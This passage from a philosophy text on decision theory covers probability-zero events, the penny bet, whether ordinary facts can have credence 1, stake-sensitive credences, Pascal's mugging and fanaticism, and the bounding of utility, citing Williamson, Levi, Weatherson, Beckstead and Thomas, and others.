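We can find out what the agent would accept after learning that the dart hit 1/2 by looking at the desirable gambles that pay nothing if it lands anywhere else. This avoids dividing by zero. The set of desirable gambles can therefore contain information about a case with probability 0 that is missing from the agent's prices before the throw.

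### The ticket and the penny bet

Now suppose the agent gains a penny if the dart misses 1/2 but loses *L* dollars if it hits. The agent has credence 1 in a miss. Accepting has expected utilities of (0.01, −*L*) on the agent's main and back-up credence functions, and refusing has (0, 0). The agent accepts because accepting is better on its main function, so it never uses the back-up function, on which accepting is far worse.

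In the theory of desirable gambles, an agent that is certain the dart will miss has a lower probability of 1 for a miss, so it will buy a $1 bet on a miss at any price below $1. If it pays $0.999999, it gains a millionth of a dollar if the dart misses and loses $0.999999 if it hits. By the third rule, the agent should also accept this gamble multiplied by 10,000, which gains a penny or loses $9,999.99. With a price closer to $1 and a larger multiplier, the same argument shows that the agent should risk any finite loss to gain a penny.

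| Procedure | Ticket or nothing? | Penny bet or refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Tie, 0 against 0 | Accept, for an expected gain of $0.01 |
| Dominance as a tie-breaker | Ticket, which weakly dominates | Accept, because there is no tie |
| Back-up credences | Ticket, (0, 1,000,000) against (0, 0) | Accept, (0.01, −*L*) against (0, 0) |
| Infinitesimals | Ticket, worth ε × 1,000,000 | Accept, since 0.01 − ε(*L* + 0.01) is above 0 |
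| Desirable gambles | Ticket, by the first rule | Accept, if the lower probability of a miss is 1 |

The repairs do not make the ticket valuable, because an agent that has just taken it for free should still sell it for a penny.

Unlike the other repairs, the rules for desirable gambles by themselves require the agent to take the ticket but not the penny bet. An agent whose lower probability for a miss is 0.999 will refuse to risk more than $9.99 to win a penny, even if its upper probability is 1. But this agent is not certain of a miss, since it would not pay 99.95 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the dart misses.

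Requiring regular credences in the ordinary real numbers would also limit the penny bet, at least where there are few enough cases to allow such credences. But Hájek argues in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* that regularity itself conflicts with the Bayesian theory of rational action, so requiring it would not make that theory safe. Infinite utilities are one source of conflict. Suppose an agent thinks it might receive an infinitely valuable reward whatever it does. If it gives this possibility a positive real credence, every option has infinite expected utility. An option that pays an extra dollar in every finite case then ties with one that does not, even though the agent has ruled nothing out.

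One could also deny that accepting the penny bet is a mistake. Easwaran discusses Timothy Williamson's version, in which someone with credence 1 in a proposition should agree to be tortured if it is false in exchange for a penny. Easwaran replies that this proves too much, because under expected utility theory someone with a credence slightly below 1 should accept the same deal. He suggests that people judge extreme outcomes partly by something other than expected utility, so we should test our intuitions with a moderate loss and a tiny gain. The bet then seems less absurd. He is right about very high credences, but a large enough loss would make the bet unacceptable at any credence below 1, though not at a credence of 1.

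It also matters what the bet is about. If the dart really is equally likely to land anywhere on the line, staking a house against a penny that it will miss 1/2 is not obviously foolish. Someone who made that bet a million times would have probability 1 of ending up $10,000 richer. Someone who bet a million times at the same stakes that harmless-looking mushrooms are harmless would probably lose the house, because people sometimes misidentify mushrooms. None of the repairs distinguishes these bets for an agent with credence 1 in both propositions. If only the mushroom bet is a mistake, the agent's error is being certain about the mushrooms.

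## Views on which ordinary facts can be certain

Some philosophers hold that a person can properly give probability 1 to everyday facts, such as the date of a battle, so certainty about a mushroom need not be an error. Each of them must explain what that person should do when someone offers the penny bet.

### Taking things as settled

The main reason for allowing such certainty is how people reason. Weatherson's *Belief* (2024) describes two baseball fans, Sully and Mack, who can each choose one of two free bets. The first pays $50 if the Boston Red Sox win this year's World Series. The second pays $60 if this year's winner is the team that won in 2004. Sully remembers that the Red Sox won in 2004, so he sees at once that the second bet pays more if they win again and is no worse if they don't. Mack wonders whether they might have won in 2005 instead, decides that 2004 is very likely, and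 chooses the second bet because it will probably do better. Both fans choose the second bet, but only Sully treats the 2004 result as settled.

Nobody could reason like Mack about everything. Each fact left open doubles the number of cases to consider, so an agent that doubted twenty independent facts would have about a million combinations to weigh. Simple inferences also become harder. Someone who accepts "A or B" and "not A" can conclude B. But Williamson (2020) points out in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief* that if each premise has a probability of 80%, the probability of B could be anything from 60% to 80%.

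Small doubts also add up. If a person has credence 0.999 in each of a thousand independent facts, their credence that all of them are true should be only about 0.37. Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, denies that people lose everyday knowledge in this way when they combine facts they know, because knowing a fact does not depend on its having a high enough probability.

People need to take many things for granted, but they can do that without having credence 1. Engineers know that Newton's mechanics is strictly false, but they rely on it because it is accurate enough for their purposes. An agent could likewise leave a small doubt out of its calculations while still having it. A philosopher who thinks that ordinary facts have probability 1 therefore needs an argument beyond the need to take things for granted.

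### Williamson on what the evidence makes certain

Timothy Williamson's argument starts from a theory of evidence. Evidence can rule out a hypothesis, be explained by it, or make it more or less probable. Williamson argues in *E = K, but what about R?* that only true propositions can do all three, and that a person has a true proposition as evidence exactly when they know it. On this view, the evidential probability of a claim is its probability given everything the person knows. If they know that a battle was in 1415, that fact is part of their evidence, so its evidential probability is 1.

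A person can become certain of a fact in this way from evidence that did not guarantee that fact. In *Knowledge-First Inferential Evidence*, Williamson discusses someone who wakes up and sees light through the curtains. Suppose the probability that the sun has risen was 0.5 beforehand and is 0.9 given the light. A few seconds later the person concludes that the sun has risen, and if they thereby come to know it, its evidential probability becomes 1. Jeffrey Dunn finds the rise from 0.9 to 1 mysterious, because the person has received no new information from outside. Williamson replies that people often gain knowledge without such information, for example when they see a familiar face and realise some minutes later whose it was.

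The last step also depends on favourable circumstances. People who see white smoke over the Sistine Chapel can know that there is a new Pope, but not if a disaffected guard made the smoke while the election was still going on. They would be just as confident in that case, but the evidential probability of a new Pope would be below 1. Unlike the certainties that conditionalisation produces, an evidential probability of 1 can later fall, because people can lose knowledge.

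Williamson distinguishes evidential probability, credence, and strength of belief. Betting is a rough guide to credence, while the strength of a belief is the person's willingness to use it as a premise in deciding what to do. In an example from Williamson's 2020 essay, Lottie has one of 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery. She bets according to the odds but has no belief about whether her ticket will lose, so if it wins, she was not mistaken about anything. Indira likewise has credence 1 that a fair coin tossed forever will land tails at least once, but she does not believe that it will.

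| Person and proposition | Evidential probability | Betting credence | Willingness to rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottie, that her ticket will lose | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | None |
| Indira, that the coin will land tails at least once | 1 | 1 | None |
| Someone who knows the date of a battle but refuses the penny bet | 1 | Below 1, judging by the refusal | High, except at extreme stakes |

The person in the last row refuses the bet because willingness to rely on a belief falls as the stakes rise. Williamson thinks there may be few propositions, if any, that people would rely on whatever the stakes. This pattern explains the refusal but does not justify it. Whether the person should refuse depends on which probabilities expected utility theory uses. Beddor, in *Shifty Evidence and Shifty Books*, says that on one natural reading it uses evidential probabilities, in which case the person should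 accept. If it uses betting credences, the person should refuse, but that leaves unexplained why they should be less confident than their evidence warrants.

Williamson denies that evidential probabilities are credences of any kind, even those of a perfectly rational agent. His example is a logical truth so complicated that, on our evidence, probably nobody is confident of it. A perfectly rational agent would be confident of it and would know that it was, so it could not have our evidence. Eder, in *Evidential Probabilities and Credences*, replies that evidential probabilities could still be the credences that a person ought to have. If Eder is right and evidence is knowledge, anyone who knows the date of the battle ought to be certain of it, and expected utility theory again implies that they should accept the bet.

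A better defence of the refusal uses Williamson's distinction between what a person's evidence supports and whether their habits of thought are good. In *E = K, but what about R?*, Williamson applies it to someone who sees a perfect illusion of blood on a knife. Their evidence doesn't support their belief, but the belief comes from the same good habits that usually give people knowledge. The penny bet can be the reverse, since a person who knows the date and accepts has excellent evidence, but accepting is a terrible habit. If one in 100,000 of the things they take themselves to know is false, staking £1 million on each of them for a penny will cost about £10 per bet on average. Refusing is therefore sensible, but anyone who defends it this way must admit that sensible people do not always maximise expected utility as calculated from their evidence.

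### Levi on being certain and changing one's mind

The philosopher Isaac Levi also allowed certainty about ordinary facts, but his account starts from the agent's own point of view. A case is a serious possibility for an agent if it is compatible with everything the agent fully believes. The agent's credences measure how likely it thinks each serious possibility is. An agent that fully believes a mushroom is a paddy straw has credence 0 that the mushroom is a death cap, and has no reason to guard against that.

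Levi held that an agent can be certain of something now and still accept that it may later have a good reason to give it up. For example, the agent may routinely believe whatever a particular laboratory reports. If the laboratory reports something that contradicts one of the agent's full beliefs, the agent will have to give up either the report or the belief. An agent may also meet a rival theory that explains so much that it deserves a fair hearing, which the agent can't give it while certain that the theory is false.

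Conditionalisation cannot lower a credence of 1, so Levi needed another way to find an agent's credences after it gives up a belief. He separated the agent's current credences from its commitments about which credences to hold with each set of full beliefs. Eder traces a similar framework back to Levi. Suppose that, going by the mushroom's appearance alone, the agent's commitments support a credence of 0.99 that it is a paddy straw, and the agent then comes to believe this fully. If the laboratory from the earlier example then reports a death cap, the agent can go back to 0.99 and then update on the report, which lowers its credence in a paddy straw to about 0.0001.

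However, Levi's agent should accept the penny bet as long as it holds the belief. The size of the possible loss is no reason to reconsider, since the agent sees no serious possibility of losing. It would have a reason if it also fully believed that this bookmaker never loses, because the offer would then contradict its belief about the mushroom. Otherwise, the agent should be cautious before it becomes certain, while it still sees a risk of error and can weigh that risk against the value of having the question settled.

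### Credences that depend on context

Roger Clarke argues in *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)* that a serious offer of a bet can reopen a question the agent had treated as closed. Daniel Greco holds a similar view. In a later exchange with Julia Staffel, *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?* (2022), Clarke compares belief to a circle and credence to an ellipse, because a circle is a special case of an ellipse.

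Suppose that a person who took every possibility seriously would have credence 0.9999 that a mushroom is a paddy straw and 0.0001 that it is a death cap. While cooking, the person ignores death caps, so their credence that it is a paddy straw is 1. Then someone offers them a bet that wins a penny if it is a paddy straw and loses their house if it is a death cap. The person starts to take death caps seriously, their credence in a paddy straw falls to 0.9999, and they should refuse to risk more than about £100 to win a penny. Their credence in a death cap rises from 0 because they are considering more possibilities, not because they have learned anything about the mushroom. Conditionalisation does not allow this change, since it can never raise a credence from 0.

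This only protects people who notice what is at stake. According to *Should credence be sensitive to practical factors?* (Gao 2022), Clarke and Greco hold that practical considerations change a person's credences only if the person consciously recognises them. In the full version of the story in *Rationality*, Coraline bets that the Battle of Agincourt was in 1415. She wins $1 if she is right and otherwise loses the number of dollars written on a slip of paper in an envelope. She saw a few minutes ago that the number was a billion, but has somehow become convinced that it is 10. The offer does not strike her as serious, so on Clarke's and Greco's views she can remain certain of the date and accept. *Rationality* attributes her mistake to her belief about the envelope, since she would also make foolish bets on other subjects if the envelope set the stakes.

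### A losing series of bets

If an agent's credences change with the stakes, a bookmaker may be able to exploit the changes. Beddor gives an example, based on one of Greco's, in which the penny bet leads to the loss. You have just seen your colleague Constance walk into the office. You think there is a 50% chance that she parked on Main Street if she is in the office, and you are sure that she did not park there if she isn't. A bookmaker offers a bet that wins you $1 if she parked on Main Street and loses you $1 if she did not. You are certain that she is in the office, so the bet seems fair and you take it.

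The bookmaker then offers you a bet in which you win a penny if Constance is in the office and lose your life if she is not. You stop being certain that she is there, and you refuse. Suppose your credence has fallen to 0.98. Your credence that she parked on Main Street is now 0.49, so your first bet has an expected loss of 2 cents. The bookmaker offers to cancel it for a penny, and you agree. You have lost a penny no matter where Constance is or where she parked.

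The bookmaker's profit depends on how far your credence falls. If it falls from 1 to *c*, the expected value of the first bet falls from 0 to −(1 − *c*) times the stake, so you would pay up to (1 − *c*) times the stake to cancel it. With a stake of $100 and a new credence of 0.9999, you would pay at most one cent. A larger first bet would earn the bookmaker more, but being offered it might make you doubt that Constance was in the office, before you had accepted. The loss is therefore small each time, though the bookmaker can repeat the trick if you become certain again after each offer.

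Beddor argues that accepting such a series of bets is not always irrational. Suppose that, instead of offering the second bet, the bookmaker gives you water from the river Lethe, which makes you forget whether you saw Constance. Your first bet now looks worse, and you pay a penny to cancel it. You have lost a penny for certain, but you acted reasonably at each step, given what you remembered. Beddor concludes that a sure loss over time shows irrationality only if the person's evidence stays the same throughout. If higher stakes can take away evidence, as drinking from the Lethe does, the person who loses to the bookmaker is unlucky but not irrational.

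If you are certain that Constance is in the office and expect to drink from the Lethe, it makes sense to write yourself a note first. Similarly, if you expect the penny bet, your present certainty seems to give you a reason to tell a friend, before you start to doubt, to accept the bet on your behalf. But that would be a terrible instruction. Clarke and Greco can reply that thinking about the instruction already makes you consider the possibility that Constance is out, so you would no longer be certain and would refuse the parking bet as well. On this reply, the bookmaker can exploit only people who do not think ahead to the second bet. The reply is not available if evidence depends on the actual stakes of the present decision, whatever the person has in mind.

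Schroeder (2017), in *Rational Stability under Pragmatic Encroachment*, objects that credences need not change with the stakes. Expected utility already accounts for a possible loss by multiplying it by the credence that it will happen. Sam, on a Ferris wheel, has credence 0.98 that her seatbelt would hold her if she leaned out. She can act as if it will hold at the bottom, where she could fall only four feet, but she should not at the top. Her credence can stay at 0.98 for the whole ride, because lowering it at the top would count the danger twice.

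Gao argues that credences that change with the stakes and the time available suit people with limited time and attention. Someone buying a sandwich for a friend tastes a sample and has credence 0.8 that it contains no peanuts. If the friend is allergic to peanuts, that credence might fall to 0.7, and if the friend has no allergy and will arrive soon, it might rise to 0.9. Such changes encourage people to check when a mistake would be serious and to decide quickly when it would not. Gao admits that they can lead to a losing series of bets, but thinks the benefits outweigh this. Gao defends only moderate changes and explicitly excludes agents whose credences jump to 0 or 1 when they are in a hurry, so the defence gives little support to the claim that everyday belief is credence 1.

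### Weatherson on long odds

Weatherson also thinks that people should stop treating a fact as settled when they face some decisions. To believe something, in the sense that matters for knowledge, is to be willing to use it as a starting point in deliberation. Weatherson compares beliefs to the street directory that drivers in Melbourne used to keep in their cars. It was the right map for driving but not for hiking, because it left out many trails and almost all information about hills. Similarly, a person can rely on a remembered date in conversation but not when betting.

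Long odds can be enough for this, even if little is at stake. In a game that Weatherson often uses, the player sees one sentence in red and one in blue, chooses a colour, and says whether that sentence is true. A right answer wins $50 and a wrong answer wins nothing. Suppose the red sentence is "Two plus two equals four" and the blue one is "The Battle of Agincourt was in 1415". Anisa has read the date in a reliable book, but she should still choose red, because choosing blue could lose her the $50 and could not gain her anything. If she took the date as settled, she would have to regard the two colours as equally good. Weatherson concludes that during the game she should think of the date as merely probable.

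*Rationality* holds that people believe *p* only if they answer each question that interests them in the same way, and for the same reasons, whether or not they first suppose that *p* is true. Anyone with a little doubt about *p* fails this condition when offered the penny bet, because they should accept it only on the supposition that *p* is true. They therefore do not know *p* while the offer is open, although they may have known it a minute earlier and may know it again afterwards.

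The ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain determines when this happens. Staking £10 to win a ten-thousandth of a penny has the same ratio, ten million to one, as staking £100,000 to win a penny. On Weatherson's view, the person should stop treating *p* as settled in both cases. If only the size of the loss mattered, they might go on treating *p* as settled in the first case, because £10 is not much money. On Weatherson's view, though, they could stake £100,000 at even odds and still treat *p* as settled if money is all they care about, because the bet is then good whether or not they suppose *p*.

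This answer to the penny bet works only if the probability of *p* is below 1. For someone whose credence is exactly 1, supposing *p* makes no difference, so long odds give them no reason to stop relying on it. Someone who has already stopped considering that *p* may be false will not find anything wrong with the bet through calculation alone.

*Rationality* therefore says that rational people also need a kind of vigilance, a disposition to replace a belief with an estimate of its probability when a mistake would be too serious. This disposition has to work without conscious reasoning about whether to drop the belief, because anyone who raises that question already doubts the belief. Vigilance can fail, for example if someone gets distracted whenever exactly a billion dollars is at stake. Some people also stubbornly rely on the same beliefs in every situation. Weatherson holds that they do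 have these beliefs, but are irrational to keep them when the odds are long.

*Rationality* also argues that a person can rationally have credence 1 in something without believing it. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin until it has landed heads twice, however long that takes. Let *B* be the claim that at least one toss lands heads, and *C* the claim that at least one toss after the first lands heads. By Williamson's argument about endless tosses, both have probability 1. But someone offered a free bet on one or the other should choose *B*, because it wins whenever *C* does and also wins if only the first toss lands heads. They should therefore not treat "if *B*, then *C*" as settled, although it also has probability 1.

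The chapter describes a similar problem in a two-player game. Each player plays a card with an arrow pointing up or down, and each gets $1 unless both play down, in which case they get nothing. Playing up weakly dominates playing down, so each may have credence 1 that the other, being rational, will play up. But if they treated this as settled, playing down would be just as good, and neither would have any reason to be so sure that the other will play up.

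These examples show that belief and credence can differ, but they do not solve the problem of the penny bet. According to expected utility theory, someone with credence 1 in *C* should stake anything on it to win a penny, whether or not they believe *C*.

### Was the credence ever 1?

Richard Jeffrey, whose updating rule lets people learn from a glimpse without becoming certain of what they saw, takes the opposing position. Schroeder cites him for the view that people have only degrees of belief, not all-or-nothing beliefs. On this view, a person who is certain of something is committed to betting on it at any odds, so anyone who refuses the penny bet for fear of losing it had some doubt all along.

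This account is simpler than one on which credences change with the context. Someone with a steady credence of 0.999999 in the date of a battle can ignore the one-in-a-million doubt in conversation, where it makes no difference. The same credence explains why they usually treat the date as settled and why they refuse the extreme bet.

Still, a refusal alone does not show what the person's credence was before the offer. Williamson warns that a long series of strange bets may create the credences it seems to reveal. If the credences already existed, the order of the bets should make little difference. We can test this with Beddor's example. The table compares someone whose credence that Constance is in the office was always 0.98 with someone whose credence falls from 1 to 0.98 when they hear the second offer.

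| Offer | Credence always 0.98 | Credence falls from 1 to 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| The $1 parking bet, before the penny bet | Refuses, because of an expected loss of 2 cents | Willing to accept it as fair |
| A penny against their life | Refuses | Refuses |
| The $1 parking bet again | Refuses | Refuses, and would pay a penny to cancel the first one |

Both people refuse to bet their lives, so we can distinguish them only by their attitudes to the parking bet. The series of bets that seemed to show that changing credences are irrational can therefore also be used to detect such credences. Someone with a steady credence will not pay to cancel a bet they accepted a minute ago, unless they have learned something or the bookmaker has distracted them.

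The test is harder when the doubt is very small. If the second person's credence falls only to 0.999999, the $1 parking bet becomes worse by a ten-thousandth of a cent. A difference of one cent would require a $10,000 stake, which might remove the person's certainty before the test began. Another test is whether a person would pay to check a fact before anyone mentions a bet. A cook who is certain that a mushroom is harmless has no reason to pay for a laboratory report. But offering to sell the report may also remove the cook's certainty, by reminding the cook of death caps.

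If long odds are enough to change a person's credence, as a version of Clarke's view could hold, even bets with small stakes cannot show whether the person was certain before the offer. Suppose we offer someone a choice between $99.995 for certain and a ticket that pays $100 if *p* is true. They should take the ticket if their credence in *p* is 1 and the money if it is 0.9999. But taking the ticket means risking $99.995 to gain half a cent, at odds of almost 20,000 to one, and those odds might create the doubt. We would then have to look at how the person reasoned before the offer. Sully never considers that the Red Sox might not have won in 2004, but we would expect that whether he was certain that they won or had a tiny doubt and no reason to think about it.

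## What an agent that is never certain pays for it

An agent that gives some credence to every possibility will refuse the penny bet once the possible loss is large enough. But if its utility has no upper limit, it will also give up any sure good for the promise of a large enough prize, however unlikely it thinks it is to get the prize.

### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines the philosopher Blaise Pascal meeting a mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to repay him by magic with extra days of happy life. Pascal gives this a probability of one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal hands over the wallet because the promise is worth 100 happy days in expectation.

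Suppose an agent has a credence of one in a trillion that a stranger will deliver a quadrillion units of utility, and the stranger asks for 5 units in return. The promise has an expected value of a quadrillion divided by a trillion, or 1,000 units, so the agent expects to gain 995 by agreeing. At credence *c*, the agent expects to gain whenever the promise exceeds 5/*c* units, so a smaller promise is enough to exploit a less sceptical agent.

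| Credence that the stranger will deliver | The agent pays 5 for any promise above |
|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 5,000 |
| One in a million | 5 million |
| One in a trillion | 5 trillion |
| 0 | no promise is enough |

An agent with credence 0 in the stranger's powers can walk away, because it gives no weight to the possibility that the powers are real. For the same reason, it would stake its house to win a penny on a bet that they are not.

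The stranger's offer depends on the agent's credence in it staying the same as the promised reward grows. In Bostrom's story, Pascal turns down an earlier offer of 20,000 livres because he doubts that the mugger has that much money. So the mugger claims that he can provide any finite amount of utility. Once Pascal gives that claim a fixed credence above 0, the mugger can promise an amount large enough to outweigh Pascal's doubt.

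A possible vast reward for refusing, perhaps from another magician who dislikes muggers, would cancel out the mugger's offer only if the two chances were almost exactly equal. With a quadrillion units at stake on each side, the agent should pay 5 units if it thinks the mugger's reward is more likely by even one part in 100 trillion.

### Infinite prizes

The historical Pascal argued that people should wager on God's existence because they might gain eternal life in heaven. If heaven has infinite utility, any positive credence in it gives the wager infinite expected utility. At credence 0, the expected utility involves zero times infinity, which is undefined in ordinary arithmetic. We cannot find this product by letting the credence shrink while the prize grows, because the result depends on how fast the prize grows. A 1/*n* chance of winning *n* units is worth 1 unit however large *n* becomes,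 but a 1/*n* chance of winning *n*² units is worth *n* units, which grows without limit.

Probability theory usually sets the product of 0 and infinity to 0. The expected value of an infinite prize is the limit of the expected values of larger and larger finite prizes. At credence 0, every finite prize has an expected value of 0, so the infinite prize does too. Without this convention, a ticket that pays eternal happiness if a dart lands on exactly 1/2, and £1 otherwise, would have an undefined expected value.

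Someone with credence 0 in God therefore has no reason to give up anything for Pascal's wager. By the same convention, if they have credence 0 in eternal damnation, they should risk it for a penny. Any ordinary credence above 0, even one in 10¹⁰⁰, makes the wager infinitely valuable.

An infinitesimal credence ε protects the agent from Bostrom's mugger, because it makes any finite reward he promises worth less than the wallet he asks for. But whether it protects the agent from Pascal's wager depends on which infinite number measures the value of heaven. The wager is worth 1 if heaven is worth 1/ε, an infinite amount if heaven is worth 1/ε², and only an infinitesimal amount if heaven is worth the square root of 1/ε. The agent would need a reason to choose one of these numbers, and writing heaven's value as ∞ does not provide one.

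### Fifty thousand trades

Fanaticism is the view that some tiny chance of a large enough good is better than any sure modest good. Expected utility theory implies it if utility has no upper limit, but one can also argue for it without that theory. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives a 0.999 probability of ten years. Each later trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

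| Trades | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 1 followed by 1,000 zeros | about 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 1 followed by 10,000 zeros | about 0.00005 |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | below 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks good, but someone who accepts them all exchanges a sure year of life for almost certain death that night. There are three ways to respond. A fanatic accepts all the trades and holds that the last ticket is the best. A "timid" person, in Beckstead and Thomas's terminology, refuses at some point, and so holds that there is some tiny drop in probability that no increase in the prize can make up for. The third response is that each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first. This gives up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better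 than C, then A is better than C.

Someone who gives up transitivity and prefers the first ticket to the last would pay a small fee to swap back, and could then start the trades again. This is a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes the general pattern, in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what choices it would face. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set aside the option of giving up transitivity and ask whether timidity or fanaticism is worse.

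### The case for fanaticism

Harris's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson illustrates the choice with two charities. A £1,500 donation to the first, which distributes mosquito nets, will very probably save a life. The second hopes to simulate brains on computers so that valuable life can continue indefinitely, but admits that this is probably physically impossible. A fanatic will prefer the second charity if success would be good enough.

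The best argument for agreeing with the fanatic concerns events you cannot affect. Kosonen sets out a version, simplified here, based on work by Wilkinson and the philosopher Jeffrey Russell. A lottery will draw one of a trillion numbered tickets. You can either save one life for certain or take a gamble that saves a trillion and one lives if ticket 1 is drawn and nobody otherwise. The same draw also determines how many lives a rescue on a distant planet will save, and your choice has no effect on that number.

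| Ticket drawn | Saved on the distant planet | Total if you choose the sure life | Total if you gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 trillion and 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 1 trillion | 1 trillion − 1 | 1 trillion | 1 trillion − 1 |

If you save one person for certain, the total number of lives saved is equally likely to be any number from one to a trillion. If you gamble, the chances are the same, except that a total of a trillion and one replaces a total of a trillion. Gambling is better if only the number of lives saved matters. If the distant rescue also shouldn't influence your choice, gambling must be better even without it. So a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving enough people is better than saving one person for certain, and the same argument with a larger lottery extends this to smaller chances.

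Avoiding the conclusion requires either letting the distant planet matter or preferring the plainly worse set of totals. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that people who reject fanaticism must let even events in ancient Egypt affect how they rank their options. Wilkinson considers fanaticism much more plausible than that.

However, infinite gambles are a problem for the principle that distant events make no difference, as Kosonen explains. Russell (2021) examines this defence of fanaticism in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this takes *n* tosses, a good game saves 2ⁿ lives and a poor game saves one fewer. The good game is better, so if distant events make no difference, two good games, one here and one far away, should be better than two poor ones. But a second coin can decide which of the two poor games saves one life and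 which saves 2 × 2ⁿ − 1. Each poor game still has the same chance as before of saving any given number of lives. Together they always save 2 × 2ⁿ lives, as many as two good games that both depend on the first coin.

The contradiction does not arise in the trillion-ticket lottery, because it has only finitely many outcomes. A fanatic could therefore keep the principle for finite cases, but would have to explain why distant events are irrelevant only in those cases. Still, the lottery shows that refusing long shots is not simply common sense.

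### The case against it

Kosonen describes a gamble that few people would accept. Satan offers to toss a biased coin. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, and Satan will then repeat the offer. If it lands heads, he will create a thousand googolplex happy planets, where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. The chance of getting even one heads in 20 million tosses is one in a googolplex. An agent with unbounded utility accepts every time, which almost certainly leads to a billion years of torture.

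In this case, the agent will almost certainly do worse in the long run by following expected utility theory. The theory's defenders therefore need an argument other than the common one that good and bad luck tend to even out in the long run.

Fanatics also face a money pump. In another of Kosonen's examples, you hold a ticket for a St. Petersburg game with a small bonus. You know that your winnings will be finite, and that once you learn the amount, you will pay $100 to exchange them for a new game without the bonus, because the new game has infinite expected utility. To prevent this, you pay $50 now to receive no more offers. You could have kept the ticket without paying anything by refusing to trade.

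Beckstead and Thomas show that this kind of trouble does not depend on expected utility theory. A fanatic can always find a prize so large that a half chance of it is better than some starting prize, then another so large that a quarter chance of it is better than the last prize, and so on. A single gamble that offers all these chances is better than every prize it could give. Two such gambles can be equally good, yet the fanatic would prefer the second gamble to any prize the first could give.

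The most disturbing consequence for an agent that is never certain is that it may keep pursuing an infinite prize it considers almost impossible. A fanatic prefers a tiny chance of some huge finite prize to any sure good, so they should also prefer the same chance of an infinite one. In Beckstead and Thomas's example, our distant descendants have become very confident that nobody can achieve anything infinitely good. They can build a utopia or use their resources to search for a way to achieve infinite value. If they are fanatics, they will devote almost everything to the search, even as each failure makes them more confident that it is hopeless. They will stop only if they become completely certain that it is, which may never happen.

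An agent that rules nothing out may have no expected utilities to compare. According to the LessWrong page *Pascal's Mugging*, Peter de Blanc proved that if an agent gives some probability to every hypothesis a computer could calculate, and its possible utilities are unbounded in a certain way, then every option's expected utility is undefined. This can happen if, for example, the agent has credences of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on in outcomes with utilities of 4, −16, 64 and so on. The terms of the sum are then 2, −4, 8, −16 and so on, and the running total swings more and more widely without settling.

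### Limiting utility

The most orthodox remedy is to set an upper and a lower limit on utility. Kosonen notes that the standard axioms for expected utility require such limits. If no outcome can be worth more than a million units, a one-in-a-trillion chance of any outcome, even heaven, is worth at most a millionth of a unit. The agent would then refuse to pay the mugger, although it would pay him if the limit were much higher.

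These limits imply that additional goods and evils matter less once there are enough of them. Beckstead and Thomas compare two gambles on a fair coin. One gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the limit, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra years.

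Limited utility can also make an agent give too much weight to small chances. In another of their examples, a utopian society has good evidence that its past was happy, but cannot rule out that earlier generations hid terrible suffering. Suppose the chance of this is one in a thousand. If the past was happy, the world is near the upper limit, and helping everyone alive might add only 0.0001 units. If the past was terrible, helping a few people might add 1 unit. A policy that helps a few people only if the past was terrible is then worth about ten times as much as one that helps everyone only if it was happy.

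The lower limit also means that a nearly certain agent should take the penny bet, as a certain agent would. Suppose no loss can be worse than a million units, and a penny is worth 0.01 units. The worst possible loss is then 100 million times the gain, so an agent with a credence above about 0.99999999 should risk any loss for the penny. Unlike an agent with credence 1, it can still refuse the bet later if it learns something that makes it less confident.

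Finally, this remedy seems to require certainty about value. Suppose someone is almost sure that there is a limit to how much good extra lives can do, but gives a little credence to a theory on which each life adds as much as the last. Beckstead and Thomas show that if this person uses expected utility to handle uncertainty about value, and follows the theories when they all agree, their overall utility is a weighted sum of the theories' utilities. That sum has no limit, however small the weight on the unlimited theory, so they should be fanatics. They could instead follow only the theory they find most credible, a view some philosophers defend, but they would then choose as if every other theory had a credence of 0.

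### Doubting large promises

Another remedy is for the agent to lower its credence in a promise as the promised amount grows. If its credence in receiving *N* units is never above 1/*N*, the promise is never worth more than 1 unit to it, so it won't pay 5. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* defends a rule like this as a way to limit the agent's losses.

According to the LessWrong page, the economist Robin Hanson suggested an independent reason for such a rule. If *N* people exist and only one of them can decide the fate of all the others, you should think it very unlikely that you are that person. This is a better reason to lower a credence than wanting to avoid an unwelcome choice. Kosonen similarly objects to giving the St. Petersburg game a probability of 0 to escape its paradoxes, because credences should depend on evidence, not convenience. But Hanson's argument concerns power over other people,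 and Kosonen notes that it is less surprising to have great power over one's own future. Hanson's argument therefore has less force against a mugger who promises to extend your own life.

A steep enough penalty also makes learning almost impossible. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a poorly dressed stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives for $5, then snaps their fingers and makes a giant silhouette appear. Suppose your initial credence that the stranger is honest was below one in a googolplex. Evidence that is a million times more likely if the stranger is honest than if they are lying removes only six of the 10¹⁰⁰ zeros from the odds against them. You should still believe that the offer is a trick after any evidence you could gather in a lifetime, much like someone whose credence is exactly 0.

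With a penalty of exactly 1/*N*, the evidence can still affect your choice. Before the silhouette appears, the offer is worth about one life, and afterwards it is worth about a million, whatever number the stranger promised. So you should pay, although you will still be almost certain it is a trick.

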